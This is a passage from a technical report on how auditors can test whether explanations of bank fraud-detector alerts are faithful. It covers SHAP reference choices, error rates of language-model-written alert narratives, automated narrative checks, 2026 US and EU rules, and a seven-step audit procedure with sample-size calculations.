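Experts can also agree more with the less faithful of two explanations. Suppose a detector's score is the value of an accidental field, such as a batch number, that is correlated with the payment amount. SHAP with background rows credits only the batch number, while SHAP with conditional expectations also credits the amount. Experts would probably prefer the second explanation because it mentions the amount, even though the detector never used it. A bank that tries several methods and keeps the one its experts like best may choose the one that best hides the detector's reliance on an artefact.

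Experts' disagreement with an explanation is more useful than their agreement. If an explanation attributes an alert to a feature that makes no sense to them, either the explainer is wrong or the detector has learned something strange, and both are worth investigating. Someone has to change the feature's value and rescore the record to find out which it is.

### When a language model writes the reason

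Some alerts now come with a written narrative instead of a list of numbers. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into text for call-centre staff and compliance officers. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) does this for alerts about money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The language model receives the ten largest of 280 SHAP values and is told to cite only those features and not to speculate. Experts periodically rate the narratives, but they could miss a reason that the text reverses unless they compare it with the SHAP values.

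*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured how often such errors occur. Five language models each wrote narratives for 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, based on the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often each detail in the narratives was correct.

| Language model | Direction of influence | Order of importance | Feature value |
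|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

Even at the best model's 1.4% error rate for direction, 1,000 narratives with three features each would contain about 42 reversed reasons, spread over 14 to 42 of the narratives. For GPT-4o mini, at least 288 of the 1,000 would contain a reversed reason. These rates may not apply to alerts, and nobody appears to have published comparable figures for fraud or intrusion narratives.

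In 86% of the direction errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, having one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini's narratives reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that greater experience goes with stability. A fraud narrative could make the same mistake, and would probably convince an analyst, if it described a small amount as a typical test of a stolen card when the small amount had lowered the score.

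*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audits one credit case in detail. Three of the narrative's four checkable claims had the wrong direction, and the narrative left out the loan amount, which had raised the predicted risk.

A language model can also produce a good argument for a wrong verdict. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, an AI agent investigated 60 uncertain cases and got 39 right, compared with 43 for a threshold on the classifier's score. The agent overruled the classifier eight times and was wrong in six of them, each time with a coherent rationale. One of the six was the case described earlier, which had a fraud probability of 0.677 and turned out to be fraud.

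### Checking the text against the numbers

Unlike the faithfulness of an attribution, the accuracy of a narrative is fairly easy to check, because the correct answers are in the attribution table. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, automate the check as follows:

1. A language model reads the narrative and lists each feature's rank, direction and value as the text describes them.
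2. An ordinary program compares this list with the SHAP table.
3. The program reports any mismatches to the language model that writes the narrative, which revises the text.

*How good is my story?* (2024) tested the first two steps by shuffling the SHAP values among the features before generating narratives. The check flagged all of these narratives. It also flagged 8 of 60 ordinary ones, one of them wrongly.

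He and Martens started with 100 narratives, 31 of which contained errors, the highest error rate of the four sets. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 both checked and rewrote the narratives, the number of faulty ones fell from 30 to 3 by the system's own count. When they added an agent that suggested smoother wording, the order of feature importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

A vague value such as "many recent purchases" passes the check whatever the actual number is. The check also covers only rank, direction and value, so it misses interpretations that a language model adds, such as "this suggests a stolen card". A bank would have to trace each of those interpretations to the record or delete it.

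The program must also use the same SHAP table as the narrative. In the running payment example, a narrative might say that the customer's usual spending counted against an alert. This is correct if SHAP uses background rows, which give usual spending a value of −1.00, but wrong if it uses conditional expectations, which give it 7.53.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) rates SHAP explanations of power-system faults before a language model puts them into words, so a good score applies to the attributions but not to the text. One of the ratings measures whether the attributions add up to the output of the model being explained. KernelSHAP forces them to, so a high score is almost automatic.

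A bank could avoid reversed reasons by having ordinary software fill in sentence templates with values from the table, such as "The amount raised the score by 11.53." These sentences would be duller to read, but any remaining error in the stated reason would come from the attributions.

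## What tests would let an auditor rely on an explanation?

US and EU law require accurate reasons for some automated decisions, mainly refusals of credit, but these requirements don't cover most fraud alerts. None of the rules specifies how to test whether an attribution is faithful, so an auditor has to design the tests. How much the auditor can prove depends largely on what the bank and its vendor will hand over.

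### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders that reject a credit application to disclose their principal reasons. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, adds in an official comment that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is nearly a definition of faithfulness. SHAP with conditional expectations is a risky basis for such a notice because it can assign importance to a factor the model never used. The comment does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it states that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

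The CFPB used to give more specific advice. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse inaccurate reasons, and it added in a footnote that lenders using post-hoc explanations had to be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against ticking reasons on a sample form that did not match the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The regulation and the official comment still stand, so lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have the circular's advice on validating explanations.

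Most fraud alerts do not trigger this duty. The notices described in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* concern credit requests that a lender has not approved. Regulation B also does not cover refusing a card purchase at the point of sale, unless the refusal amounts to something more, such as closing the account. A customer whose payment the bank blocks therefore has no general right to reasons under this regulation. But if a lender rejects a loan application because of a fraud score, the notice has to reflect that the score was a factor.

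On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers fraud detectors that use statistics or conventional machine learning, but excludes hand-written rules and generative AI. For a single alert, the guidance could therefore apply to the detector but not to the rule that stopped the payment or the language model used to word the reason.

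The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or legal violations that result from poor model management. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, as a practical way to assess models whose theory is hard to evaluate, and does not recommend that banks check whether those measures are accurate. Such a check would fit its general principle of "effective challenge", or critical review by independent experts with enough standing to force changes.

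In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI. OCC (2026) lists fraud detection as a covered use, but according to a footnote, the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than to conventional models. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

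In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but a formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

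The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, and the Court's suggested answer is close to a counterfactual explanation. This right can cover a fraud alert only if no person plays a real part in the decision and its effects are serious. Automatically freezing someone's account might qualify, while holding a payment for an hour until an analyst looks at it probably would not. A vendor's score can count as the decision, because the Court ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself a decision if another company relies heavily on it. Member states may restrict the right to prevent crime.

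The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. Its right to an explanation of individual decisions covers only systems on the high-risk list, so it does not normally apply to fraud alerts. A bank that also used its fraud score to set credit limits could not rely on the exemption.

A stored reason for an alert can matter even if no rule required the bank to produce it. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, Gilfix and Gicqueau expect documented alerts to shape lawsuits over the exploitation of elderly customers, including disputes about what a bank knew before it released a payment. An unfaithful reason would give the court a false account of what triggered the alert.

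### Seven steps and the access they need

The table sets out a procedure that an auditor could follow. Nobody appears to have run all seven steps on one detector.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses | Access needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Reasons too vague to test | Clear claims that are false | The printed reason and its documentation | Published argument, no trials |
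| 2. Fix and justify the reference | Reasons that depend on a convenient choice | Errors that every reference shares | The explainer's settings, and queries | Published tests, including one on accounting fraud |
| 3. Log the queries | Impossible records behind an explanation | Possible records that almost never occur | A full log of queries and replies | A proof, but no counts from real audits |
| 4. Compare with random features | Lists unrelated to the score | Lists that beat chance but omit a main cause | Queries | Published tests on card payments |
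| 5. Randomise the model | Explanations that ignore the detector | Explanations that respond to it wrongly | The detector's weights, or the means to retrain it | Published for neural networks, inferred for other detectors |
| 6. Give a copy a known driver | Calculation errors, and reasons edited to look sensible | Faults that arise only with the real drivers | A copy, or control of the link between detector and explainer | Published for purpose-built models, inferred for a bank's detector |
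| 7. Repeat after retraining | Results that have expired | Changes between two rounds of tests | Every version of the detector | Published measurements, but the schedule is inferred |

An internal auditor may not have to run all of these steps. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal audit generally doesn't repeat the bank's own validation but judges whether it is rigorous. The validators could run the steps and keep the logs, and the auditor could rerun a sample.

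### Claim and reference

Suppose the printed reason for the running payment, with an amount of 2 and usual spending of 0, is "main reason: transaction amount". This could mean at least three things:

- The alert would disappear if the amount were typical for this customer. That is true, because an amount of 0 gives a score of 0.
- An amount of 2 is enough for an alert, whatever the customer usually spends. That is false, because the score is only 4 when usual spending is 1.8.
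- The amount has the largest Shapley value. That is true for all three versions of SHAP described earlier.

A bank that has not chosen between these meanings cannot fail a test, because it can always switch to another meaning. Shanklin and colleagues argue that every measure of faithfulness tests some claim attributed to the explanation, so the claim has to be stated before a measure is chosen. Writing down the claim requires no access to the detector. If nobody at the bank can state it, the auditor can stop there and report that the reason given for the alert is untestable.

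The reference values should match the claim being tested. If the claim is about what is "typical for this customer", they should come from that customer's own payments, because an average over all customers would test a different claim. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. For SHAP on a fraud detector, an auditor would need at least the rule for filling in absent features, the background rows and their dates, the number of sampled sets, the random seed and the software version.

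Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show that a slightly wrong reference can make an attribution method fail. They set the weights of an image classifier by hand, so they knew which pixels it used and which colour counted as background. Integrated Gradients passed their test when its reference was the true background, a very dark grey with a value of 20 in each colour channel on a scale of 0 to 255, but failed when the reference was black, with a value of 0.

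Nobody knows the true reference for a bank's detector, so the auditor can explain each sampled alert with every reference the claim allows, such as the customer's last 20 payments and the last 50, and count how often the main reason changes. If it changes often, the bank's choice of reference determines the reason as much as the detector does. Even if the reason never changes, the references may share a fault.

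### The explainer's queries

An off-data query can change an explanation without leaving a trace in the result, so the auditor needs a log. El-Mahmoud and colleagues define leakage probability as the chance that at least one query in a run breaks a declared rule, and note that estimating it requires complete records of the queries and replies.

The leakage probability is too coarse for methods that send thousands of queries. If each query independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule, a run of 2,000 queries has an 86% chance of containing at least one that does. The share of queries that break a rule is more informative, and knowing whether those queries could have changed the stated reason is more informative still.

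An auditor can check whether a SHAP explanation depends on how the detector scores impossible traffic, because each attribution is a weighted sum of the detector's scores. In the earlier network example, one impossible flow had an unknown score *s*, and the attributions were 5 − *s*/2 for the protocol and 5 + *s*/2 for the SYN flags. If scores cannot be negative, the flags have the larger attribution unless *s* is 0, when the two tie. Apart from that tie, "mainly the flags" is true whatever the impossible flow's score, while "half protocol, half flags" is true only when *s* is 0. This check follows from the algebra, but nobody appears to have tried it in an audit.

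KernelSHAP's queries are small enough to store. For an alert with 30 features, it sends about 211,000 queries, which take up about 26 megabytes with their scores, at four bytes per number. TreeSHAP reads the trees directly and sends no queries, but its interventional version gives the same answer as mixing values from different records, so the auditor can generate those mixtures and check them against the rules.

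El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish three standards for a record, of which passing every rule is the lowest. A record can obey the rules but be unlike anything in the data. It can also look ordinary as a row of numbers although no sequence of real events, such as packets sent over a network, would produce it. The auditor needs realistic data to detect the first fault and knowledge of how the bank computes its features to detect the second.

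### A harder control than chance

A deletion test on one alert needs enough random feature lists for a fair comparison. If deleting an explanation's top five features moves the score further than deleting any of 99 random lists of five, the result is unlikely to be luck, because a random list would beat 99 others only once in 100 tries. But random lists are easy to beat, so the auditor should also compare the explanation with a harder control, the list of features furthest from their medians. If the explanation does no better than that list, the test gives the auditor no reason to prefer it. The need for this control is inferred from the weakness of the published tests, and results for fraud detectors are lacking.

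The replacement values also need checking. Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built network to grade three common tests that work by changing the input. They compared each test's ranking of a set of attribution methods with the correct ranking. They repeated this with a network that responded erratically to colours missing from its data, as trained models often do.

| Test | Agreement with correct ranking, predictable network | Agreement, erratic network |
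|---|---|---|
| Insert the top features first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Delete the top features first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Correlate attributions with score changes for random groups | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. All three tests became less reliable when the replacement pixels were unfamiliar to the network, and the insertion test became useless. The results favour the correlation test, at least for images. Unfamiliar replacements may be a bigger problem for anomaly detectors, because these are meant to give unfamiliar records high scores. A bad replacement can raise the score and hide the effect of removing a true cause. The auditor should log the test's own queries and check them against the same rules as the explainer's queries.

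### Does the explanation change when the detector does?

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image network's trained weights with random ones and explained the same images again. Explanations of what the network had learned should have changed completely, but some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced almost the same explanations as before.

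An auditor can randomise an autoencoder's weights in the same way. For a fraud classifier, the bank could shuffle the fraud labels and retrain. An isolation forest or a Mahalanobis detector has no labels, so the bank could instead shuffle each column of the training data separately. This keeps the range of every feature but destroys the relations between features.

Shuffling the columns in the running example removes the correlation of 0.9, so the retrained detector's score is *a*² + *b*². The payment's score falls from 21.05 to 4. The table shows the payment's attributions before and after, with absent features still filled in from the original data.

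| Version of SHAP | Original detector: amount, usual spending | Shuffled detector: amount, usual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Average record as reference | 21.05, 0 | 4.00, 0 |
| Background rows | 20.05, −1.00 | 3.00, −1.00 |
| Conditional expectation | 11.53, 7.53 | 4.62, −2.62 |

With either of the first two versions, the amount ranks first for both detectors, and the attribution to usual spending does not change. The amount's attribution falls sharply, so these explanations do depend on the detector, but an auditor who compared only the rankings would conclude otherwise. The explanations still have a weakness, because neither ranking shows whether the detector checks that the two values match. Only the conditional version gives usual spending a different sign.

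The auditor should compare the trained detector's attributions with those from several randomised detectors, checking their sizes as well as their order, to see how much similarity to expect. Some similarity is harmless, because a method that multiplies slopes by feature values will tend to give larger attributions to larger values whatever the weights are. No published threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable similarity for fraud detectors.

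Failing this test is much stronger evidence against an explainer than passing it is in the explainer's favor. An explainer that never queries the detector, such as COIN, fails because its answer cannot change when the detector does. But an explainer that picked features at random for each new detector would pass easily.

### A detector with a known driver

Hand-built networks allow a stricter test, because the correct explanation is known. The main classifier in *AttributionLab* counts the pixels of each target colour and reports the most common one. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, comparable to a small working network. Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand because designing the data does not ensure that a trained network will use the intended features. In one trial, a trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects near the edge of the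 picture, although the researchers had intended it to use those in the centre too.

One test scored each explanation by how well it matched the pixels that the network used, with a pass mark of 0.5 out of 1. DeepSHAP, the method behind the DeepExplainer software, passed when the test ignored the direction of each pixel's influence, but failed when the test counted positive and negative influences separately. In a fraud alert, a reason with the wrong direction presents evidence of innocence as evidence of fraud. LIME's result depended on how the software grouped pixels into features. One grouping failed, one passed at 0.5 but not at a stricter mark of 0.6, and one passed at both.

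Zhang and colleagues point out that a method that fails the test is unreliable for at least one model, but passing doesn't show that it is faithful for others. They also used only image networks. An auditor checking a bank's detector can instead copy the detector and add a known cause of alerts to the copy.

One way is to place a small program between the detector and the explainer. The program passes on every query but adds 10 points to the score of any payment that has both a new device and a foreign card. Suppose 5% of the background rows have a new device, 10% have a foreign card and 2% have both. For a payment with both features, the added term is worth 0.2 on average when neither is fixed, 1.0 with only the device fixed, 0.5 with only the card fixed, and 10 with both. The attributions should therefore rise by

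device: ½(1.0 − 0.2) + ½(10 − 0.5) = 5.15

card: ½(0.5 − 0.2) + ½(10 − 1.0) = 4.65

No other attribution should change, because the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of those functions' Shapley values. If the explainer gives increases clearly different from those expected, it has sampled too few sets of features, used background rows other than those the bank declared, or altered the results.

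The program needs no access to the detector's internals and works with any explainer that only queries the detector. TreeSHAP reads the model's trees directly, so for a gradient-boosted model the auditor would instead add one small tree with two splits, which has the same effect on the log-odds. LIME, extracted rules and written narratives have no exact expected values, but the added pair should at least appear in them.

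It is worth repeating the test with an implausible driver, such as a batch number ending in 7. If that driver is missing from the printed reasons, some part of the system may be selecting reasons because they sound right. The staff who run the explainer should not know which driver the auditor added.

Rawal and colleagues ran a similar test on credit and criminal-justice models whose hidden drivers they knew, and Antwarg and colleagues ran one on small autoencoders. Nobody appears to have tried it on a working fraud detector. The expected values above are certain, but we don't know how often real systems would miss them. The test also provides little evidence about alerts that depend weakly on hundreds of features, because the added driver is strong and simple.

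### How many alerts to check

The auditor has to define what counts as a failure before sampling. For example, an explanation that names two features could fail if the score stays above the threshold after the auditor replaces both with typical values for that customer.

If a share *p* of all alerts would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen alerts all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if 59 alerts all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A limit of 1% takes 299 alerts. If some alerts fail, the sample has to be larger:

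| Failures allowed | Alerts needed to show a rate below 5% | Alerts needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A test that allows no failures will often reject a good explainer. An explainer with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 alerts without a failure, but an 87% chance of passing a test that allows two failures in 124. The auditor must choose the row in advance, because adding alerts until the explainer passes would make the stated confidence false.

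The calculation assumes that the results are independent. For a conclusion about a given period, the auditor can ensure this by choosing alerts at random from the whole period, as long as the sample is a small part of that period's alerts. Consecutive alerts may not be independent, because they may come from one attack. Suppose 59 alerts come from six fraud campaigns, and the alerts in each campaign pass or fail together. The auditor then has only six independent results, and six passes show only that the failure rate is below 39%. The same problem arises when the auditor predicts next quarter's failure rate, because the campaigns will be different.

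An overall limit can also hide a bad result for a small group. If 2% of alerts concern business accounts, a random sample of 59 has a 30% chance of including none of them. An auditor who wants a 5% limit for each of five groups needs 90 passes in each, because each group must reach 99% confidence for all five together to reach 95%.

None of these figures measures faithfulness in general. They limit how often explanations fail the chosen test, with the chosen replacement values.

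### After the detector is retrained

Test results apply only to the version of the detector that was tested. Ozechi's tests showed that explanations made before retraining are a poor substitute for new ones, so after retraining the auditor should repeat steps 2 to 6 on new explanations with a fresh sample. If features are correlated, a changed reason for the same payment is not in itself a failure.

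For past alerts, the bank should archive the detector, the explainer's settings, the background rows and the threshold used for each alert. The threshold may change daily, and a counterfactual is true only for the threshold used to calculate it. The auditor can test the archive by recomputing the scores and attributions for old alerts. If the results differ from those on file by more than rounding or a recorded random seed can explain, the archive is incomplete or the stored figures were produced with a different setup.

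Each retraining should trigger the tests, because a calendar schedule alone could miss one. This is an inference from Ozechi's results and from the way counterfactuals fail after model updates. No study has compared testing schedules.

### What outputs alone cannot show

Some auditors receive only a file of past records and scores, which they can use to refute a claim. For example, if the bank says it blocks every payment above $900 to a new payee, one such payment in the file that went through disproves the claim. The auditor can also check whether a surrogate matches the recorded alerts.

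The file cannot show what the detector would have done with a different value, because nobody gave the detector that value. Comparing similar records helps only if they differ in nothing else that affects the score. If two features always occurred together, such as nationality and app language in the earlier example, the records are consistent with a detector that uses either one, and more records of the same kind would not show which. An auditor with only this file therefore cannot confirm that a named feature drove a score, or that the detector ignored a protected one. The auditor also cannot tell from the file whether the bank left anything out.

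An auditor who can submit new records and see their scores can run the deletion test, check counterfactuals and compare references. If the system returns only "alert" or "no alert", much of this testing is impossible, because the auditor can't properly check attributions that divide up a score without seeing the score. In the running example, lowering the payment's amount from 2 to 1.5 cuts its score from 21.05 to 11.84, but the alert remains, so the auditor would see no effect.

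Even unlimited queries cannot establish some conclusions. Two detectors can give every possible record the same score but compute it differently, so queries cannot support claims about internal steps. Queries also cannot prove that the system answering the auditor is the one that handles customers' payments. Rescoring past alerts would expose a crude substitute, but a dishonest owner could build one that matches the detector on every record already on file. Randomising the weights requires access to the detector itself, or an owner willing to do it honestly.

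Cost also limits access. Testing 59 stored explanations, each against 99 random lists, takes about 6,000 queries. Recomputing the same explanations with KernelSHAP, using 30 features and 100 background rows, takes about 12 million. An auditor who pays a vendor per query may be able to afford only the first test, which doesn't show whether the explainer followed its declared settings.

The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that vendors may withhold code, data and methodology, but it still calls validation of vendor products, by internal or outside parties, an important part of managing model risk. A bank can most easily obtain access before it signs the contract. It could ask for queries to archived versions, full logs for a sample of alerts, and altered copies that the vendor builds to the auditor's instructions. The vendor should commit to its settings in writing before the auditor picks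 the alerts, so that it cannot tailor them to those alerts.
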